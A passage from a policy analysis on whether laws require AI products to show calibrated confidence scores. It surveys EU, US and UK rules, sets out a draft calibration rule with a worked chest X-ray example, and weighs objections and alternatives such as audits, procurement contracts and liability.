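None of these texts expressly requires a product to show a confidence score on each output or an existing score to be calibrated. The best argument for an implied duty is based on Article 13 of the EU AI Act, but that article does not yet apply to anyone, and a provider could probably comply by explaining or removing a misleading score. The unfinished European standards might settle what Article 13 requires. A regulator could ask for calibration results when it reviews a particular medical device, and a buyer can require them in a contract.

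For comparison, the table includes the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

| Rule | Confidence on each output | Product accuracy | Training data | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Not mentioned, but deployers must be able to interpret outputs | Yes, to deployers | When appropriate, to deployers | No specific rule |
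| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | No | Test results to regulators on request; capabilities and limitations to companies building on the model | Public summary | No specific rule |
| California AB 2013 (since January 2026, under appeal) | No | No | Public summary, generative AI only | No specific rule |
| FDA rule for medical image analysers | No | Yes, on the label | Test data required; development data only recommended, in draft guidance | No false or misleading labelling |
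| US health-software rule (since January 2025, removal proposed) | No | Yes, to clinical users | Yes, to clinical users | No specific rule |
| Virginia police face recognition law (since 2022) | No | 98% true positives in a NIST test; police publish data or links from outside tests | No | No specific rule |
| UK data-protection guidance | Records should mark outputs as guesses, with no number required | No published figure required | Records should show the source of the data behind an inference | No specific rule |
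| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Only if the seller makes a claim about it | Only if the seller makes a claim about it | Only if the seller makes a claim about it | Sellers need evidence for factual claims |

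## Proposals to make confidence disclosure compulsory

No current law expressly requires calibrated confidence scores, so a duty to provide them would need new rules. Few people have called for such a duty. Most of the relevant proposals are for something else, such as giving regulators more evidence, or recommend uncertainty estimates as good practice.

### Demands for a legal duty or a condition of use

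One of the firmest demands concerns software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, which some American judges consult when they decide on bail or sentences. According to the Partnership on AI's *Requirement 5*, nobody should use such a tool unless it can give good measures of its own certainty, both in general and for each person. (The Partnership is a non-profit organisation whose members include large technology companies.)

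Its example is a tool whose "high risk" label corresponds to a 60% chance of reoffending. The tool's estimated range for that chance might be as narrow as 55% to 65% or as wide as 30% to 90%, but the judge would see the same label. A developer can obtain a range by drawing many random samples from the training data, building a model on each and measuring how much their predictions differ. The display would then change from "35%" to "It is 80% likely that this person's chance is between 20% and 50%."

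If the tool is calibrated, about 60% of the defendants it scores at 60% will reoffend, whether the range is narrow or wide. A wide range means that the score depends heavily on which past cases the developer happened to have, which gives the judge a good reason to look for more information. But the range does not account for faults shared by all the data. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, every model will learn the same distortion and the range may stay narrow. The Partnership acknowledges this limit and suggests using separate, better data to estimate the effect. It also accepts that nobody has fully worked out how to display uncertainty, and wants users to practise on simulated cases. Its requirement is a condition for using the tools, with no regulator or penalty attached.

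In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025), researchers at Northumbria University, told a parliamentary committee that companies selling AI to public bodies should have "statutory responsibilities" to reveal how they developed their software and how it works. The proposal does not mention confidence scores. Companies would give the information to the buyer, such as a police force, and to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. The researchers cite the Post Office scandal, in which defendants had to show that the Horizon accounting software was wrong. Such a duty would help a suspect identified by a face search, especially if "how it works" included error rates at the threshold used.

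The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) proposes giving British regulators the power to make companies generate evidence about high-risk systems. The society argues that existing documents often leave out the most important behaviour, and that companies have little incentive to run tests that might reveal harm. It also thinks AI tutors should show users their uncertainty about a pupil's level of understanding. This is close to a demand for a confidence score on each output, but the society points out that no regulator in England is clearly responsible for checking AI tutors. In its March paper, the society had already asked regulators to adopt a common framework requiring companies to quantify uncertainty. For every high-stakes use, it also wanted evidence of how the system performs on data unlike its training data.

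The best-known campaign for an AI "ingredients list" comes from the Transparency Coalition, an American advocacy group. Its *AI Transparency For the Greater Good* argues that the law should make developers document their training data, and that this is as simple as printing the ingredients on a can of soup. The group supported California's AB 2013 and offers a form that it says meets the law's requirements. The form's fields largely follow the law's twelve items and, like them, leave out accuracy and the number of people in the data. This information is less useful to a doctor than an ingredients list is to someone with a peanut allergy, because reading "images, 2016 to 2023, commercial licence" tells the doctor almost nothing about whether to believe the next diagnosis.

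### Recommendations of good practice

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, encourage developers to report uncertainty but do not call for a law requiring it. They argue that research on transparency has concentrated on explaining why a model gave an answer, although an explanation may not reveal that the model lacks the information to answer. They also insist that scores be calibrated first, because uncalibrated scores give people false information. A law that required every product to show a score but did not require anyone to check it could therefore leave users worse informed than no law at all.

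Kompa, Snoek and Beam write in *Second opinion needed* (2021) that uncertainty estimates "should become a required part" of bringing medical models into clinical practice. They address developers and clinicians, and propose no statute or penalty. They want models to be able to answer "I don't know" and pass the case to a doctor. None of the four widely cited medical models they examined could do this.

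Kompa and colleagues illustrate the idea with two patients whose estimated risks of heart disease were 55% and 65%. They trained 1,000 models on resampled data and found that the estimates varied about twice as much for the second patient, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points compared with 7.6 for the first. A doctor might order more tests for the second patient before acting on the score.

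Later medical papers repeat the recommendation. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, recommends that programs give an uncertainty estimate and advise when to consult a dermatologist. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital team that built a model for a rare tumour and could not get more data. Its radiologists wanted to know how sure they could be about a new patient. The team found prediction uncertainty hard to explain to them, and a legal duty to display it would not make this easier.

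### What legislators have proposed

No bill that would require probabilities in advertisements appears to exist, and essays arguing for one are hard to find. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 US state bills on chatbots. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) explains that the "transparency" sections of such bills would make companies tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The companies would not have to say how likely the system's answers are to be right.

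New York came closer in March 2026, when its legislature passed A 3411, a bill of 30 lines (LexBlog 2026). It would have required owners, licensees and operators of generative AI systems to display a conspicuous notice that the systems' outputs may be inaccurate (Alston Privacy 2026). The bill's sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, had a personal reason for it, because in 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them.

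Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would have put warnings on fiction and art, and she thought it might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against the bill, which had passed almost unanimously.

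The warning would have told users little, because it would have been the same beside every answer, whether a false allegation or a correct train time. Hochul's objection to covering fiction would not apply to a rule limited to products that give factual answers, such as X-ray classifiers. Such a rule could still be challenged as compelled speech, as AB 2013 has been.

Other bills concern training data. The CLEAR Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would fine companies that fail to disclose the works they used to train generative AI, according to PYMNTS. It is meant to protect creators' intellectual property, so it would not help anyone judge the accuracy of an AI's outputs.

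Congress also has two broader transparency bills. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* (2026) reports on one that Representative Sara Jacobs co-sponsored in April. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a September bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Congress could amend either bill to cover calibration.

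### A draft rule

A rule on confidence scores would have to specify which products it covers, which number they must report, whose data to test that number on, how much error to allow, who sees and who checks the result, and what happens after a failure. The draft below is an illustration.

> (1) This rule covers classifiers sold to help people make decisions about someone's health, liberty, job or credit, if testers can establish the right answer for a random sample of cases. (2) With each answer, the product must give the probability that the answer is correct. Sellers may group probabilities into bands. (3) The seller must test the probabilities on a random sample of recent cases from at least three customers, excluding any cases used to build or adjust the product. (4) At each level of confidence, the seller must show that the stated probability is within five percentage points of the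 share of answers that were right. (5) Users must be able to see the probability. The seller must publish the results for each level of confidence and for the main groups of people. (6) A laboratory chosen by the regulator must repeat the test every two years and after each major update. (7) A seller that fails must correct or remove the probabilities within 60 days, and customers may cancel their contracts. The regulator may fine sellers that publish false results.

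Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, which gave 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence, reads chest X-rays. Clause 4 would produce these results.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 5 points | −1.9 to 11.9 |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points | 4.8 to 15.2 |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points | 6.9 to 13.1 |

The outcome depends on who has to prove what. If the regulator had to prove that a gap exceeded five points, the product would fail only at 95%, because the other two ranges include smaller gaps. Under the draft, the seller has to prove that each gap is within five points, so the product fails at all three levels.

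Placing the burden of proof on the regulator would reward sellers for running small tests. If a seller tested only 40 answers with 95% confidence scores and 34 were right, the gap would be the same ten points, but the range for the true gap would run from about −1 to 21 points. The regulator could not then prove that the scores were too high.

Placing the burden of proof on the seller makes testing expensive. Suppose the company corrects the scores to exactly 55%, 70% and 85%. With 200 answers at the lowest level, it still could not pass, because the margin of error alone is seven points. To have a 90% chance of passing at each level, it would need about 1,300 answers at the lowest, 1,100 at the middle and 660 at the highest, a total of roughly 3,000 labelled X-rays.

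A five-point margin is also too generous near the top of the scale. A product that displayed 99% could be wrong 6% of the time, six times the stated rate. For scores above 90%, the rule could instead cap the error rate at one and a half times the stated rate. To prove compliance at 99%, a seller would need around 4,000 answers with that score. A seller with fewer could display "over 95%".

Clause 3 covers the seller's existing customers, but a new hospital may have different scanners and patients. The rule should therefore also stop sellers from forbidding customers to run and publish their own tests.

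Clause 1 leaves out some of the decisions that matter most. Nobody can check a hiring program on a random sample of applicants, because the rejected ones never do the job. The reoffending tools that worried the Partnership on AI have the same problem. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot learn whether that person would have reoffended. A seller could test its scores only on released defendants, and because judges choose whom to release, the results might not hold for those kept in jail.

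A face search would need a different number, such as the expected count of false candidates suggested earlier.

### Where the draft fails for a chatbot

The same seven clauses are much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

| Part of the rule | X-ray classifier | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Sold for a stated medical use | Writes poems, computer code and medical advice |
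| Number | Probability that the label is right | One answer may make eight claims, or none that anyone can check |
| Test data | Recent scans from customers | Private conversations on constantly changing topics |
| Tolerance | Five points at each level | The result depends on which questions the tester chooses |
| Who sees it | A trained radiologist | Anyone, and the wording may suggest more certainty than the number |
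| Checker | A laboratory with labelled scans | A laboratory with experts in every subject |
| Remedy | Refit the scores | A correction for one subject may make another worse |

Choosing the test questions is the hardest problem, because a model's calibration can vary widely from one test to another, as the section on language models showed. A regulator that chose the questions would largely decide whether the product passed. Companies would also train their models for that test.

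The draft could work for a chatbot sold for one narrow task, such as telling taxpayers whether they can claim a particular deduction, because tax lawyers can work out the right answers to a random sample of real questions. For general-purpose models, regulators could require companies to publish calibration results on several named benchmarks, which Hu and colleagues want developers to do voluntarily. Buyers could then compare models, but users would not learn how likely a particular answer was to be right.

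### Objections and replies

Critics could object that a score such as "87.3%" is far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. This is a good reason to limit the precision displayed. If tests can establish only that a group of answers is right between 80% and 90% of the time, the product should display that range or a band.

Users may also misread the number, or lose confidence in a useful product when they see how uncertain it is. However, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that giving a range instead of a single figure does not generally make people trust scientists less. Very wide ranges may do so, as in one experiment where people trusted scientists less after seeing a wide range for future COVID-19 deaths.

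Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar danger in medicine. If a model gave 95% ranges for the stage of a patient's breast cancer, many healthy patients' ranges might include early cancer, and doctors might start to ignore the model. Bhatt and colleagues suggest showing the middle half of the likely values instead. That range would look more useful, but the display would have to make clear that the true value lies outside it half the time.

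Trusting a system is different from making good decisions with it, and in the experiments described earlier, accurate scores often did not improve people's decisions. The draft should therefore let a seller hide the score from users if a trial shows that seeing it worsens their decisions, as long as the buyer still receives it.

The main expense for small firms would be labelling. Suppose two radiologists each spend three minutes on each of 3,000 X-rays and charge $250 an hour. The labels would cost $75,000, which is 0.15% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million but 15% for one with sales of $500,000. A regulator could reduce this expense by keeping a secret set of labelled scans and testing every product on it, much as NIST tests face recognition software. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because their errors harm patients just as much.

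Trade secrets are a weaker objection to this rule than to a rule on training data. A table showing how often answers marked 80% were right reveals nothing about where a company got its data. Disclosing the probabilities carries some risk, because a competitor can train a copy of a product on its outputs more easily if they include detailed probabilities for every class. The draft requires only one probability per answer, which the seller can round.

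A seller could try to pass by showing the same number beside every answer. This could satisfy clause 4, but the published table would have only one row, which would warn buyers. A seller could also cheat by choosing easy scans, so the laboratory should select the sample. Sellers might also understate their confidence to avoid penalties, so the tolerance applies in both directions.

The lack of an agreed right answer is the most serious objection. Even for X-rays, the reference labels contain mistakes. Suppose a program that answers yes or no reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but 5% of the reference labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The program will agree with the labels only 90.5% of the time, so it will seem overconfident by 4.5 points, nearly the whole tolerance. A panel of specialists or a later CT scan would provide better labels, and the seller should state which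 it used. Where experts disagree about most cases, or where the outcome depends on the decision itself, a regulator should not require sellers to disclose a probability of being "right".

### Three disclosure fallacies and the lessons of food labels

Even a well-drafted disclosure rule may achieve little. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine laws on training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* and identify three "disclosure fallacies": the disclosures do not serve the law's aims, nobody enforces them properly, and they do not change what companies or customers do.

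AB 2013 illustrates the mismatch between aims and disclosures. It requires developers to state whether their training data include personal information. People who want to know whether a company used their photographs would need a way to search the data, which no current policy requires. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the public would need a large random sample, or all of it. Even perfectly representative data would not guarantee a fair model, and a developer can sometimes correct for unrepresentative data during training.

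Part of the mismatch came from lobbying. Opponents of the California bill argued that it would expose trade secrets and that its terms were unclear. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges instead of exact counts. When the law took effect, OpenAI and Google published brief, general statements. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that no company's disclosure was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

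Their main evidence on enforcement comes from American food labels, which campaigners often cite as a model for AI. In random samples from 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped this kind of checking. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. The 48% figure shows that errors can be common even when the law specifies what to print and a laboratory can measure it. But it is old and covers only two vitamins, so it does not show that half of today's labels are wrong.

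Consumers cannot sue under federal law over a false food label, but competitors can. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice. AI companies could similarly sue one another over false claims, but they would tend to challenge the claims that cost them sales rather than those that endanger the public.

Under AB 2013, a developer that discloses its use of copyrighted books may prompt a lawsuit that costs far more than the penalty for disclosing too little.

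A calibration rule for confidence scores would be easier to enforce than a rule requiring developers to describe their training data, provided that someone pays for testing. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether such a description is complete, but they can test an X-ray classifier's scores using labelled scans, without access to its training data or code.

The third fallacy applies to both kinds of disclosure. Shen and colleagues note that American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which are too many to absorb and have not stopped predatory lending. Customers also need a better product to switch to. If every chatbot learned from much the same web pages, disclosing that gives customers no reason to choose one over another.

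Companies may also respond to a disclosure requirement in ways that defeat its purpose. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. For AI, the equivalent would be a warning of possible error on every output.

Shen and colleagues recommend that each law have one clear aim, a standard format and a public website for all the disclosures. They also want laws to help journalists, researchers and other intermediaries interpret the information for everyone else. This approach suits calibration tables, because few patients would read them but a hospital's statistician or a consumer magazine could use them to compare products.

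### Alternatives to disclosure

A legislature could instead ban products that fall below a minimum accuracy, as Virginia does for police face recognition. A ban protects people who never read disclosures, but it can exclude useful products. The classifier in the worked example is right 74.5% of the time, so a floor of 80% would exclude it. If it answered only the 500 cases at its highest confidence level and passed the rest to a doctor, its answers would be right 85% of the time. A sensible floor would therefore apply only to the cases a product answers, and the seller would have to state what share it declines.

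Independent testing addresses sellers' temptation to choose flattering data. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and Consumer Reports, asked the US Senate to make independent audits of advanced AI models compulsory. The groups are mainly concerned about catastrophic risk, and their letter does not mention calibration, but auditors could check that too. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists an enacted Virginia measure on independent verification organisations for AI. An audit without published results would help the regulator more than the buyer, so testing works best when combined with disclosure.

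Large buyers can require disclosure without waiting for a law. A hospital group could refuse to buy a classifier unless the seller provides a calibration table, allows a test on local scans and agrees to a refund if the scores fail. The contract can define what counts as a right answer for that hospital's patients, which a national rule cannot do. A seller that dislikes the terms can look for other customers, so a complaint about compelled speech would be weaker than it would be against a law. Small clinics could use larger buyers' results if the contracts allowed publication. The duties that Jorgensen and colleagues propose would give every public body some of this leverage.

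Liability avoids having to choose a metric, because a court looks at the injury. New Jersey's A5607, introduced in October 2026, would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers responsible for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that users could sue for damages and that each breach of the bill's specific requirements could cost $5,000. The bill was still in committee in November. In Congress, a House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

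This approach suits general-purpose chatbots better than the draft rule does, since nobody has to define calibration for every possible conversation. But it works only after someone has been hurt, and only if that person knows an AI system was involved and can show that it caused the harm. A rejected job applicant may be unable to do either. Strict liability also does little to reward a company for reporting confidence honestly, because the company would have to pay for an injury whether the score was 60% or 99%. The company might respond by attaching low confidence to every answer. To connect an injury to a faulty system, a claimant would often need the records that a disclosure rule or a purchasing contract would produce, such as the score shown at the time and the results of earlier tests.
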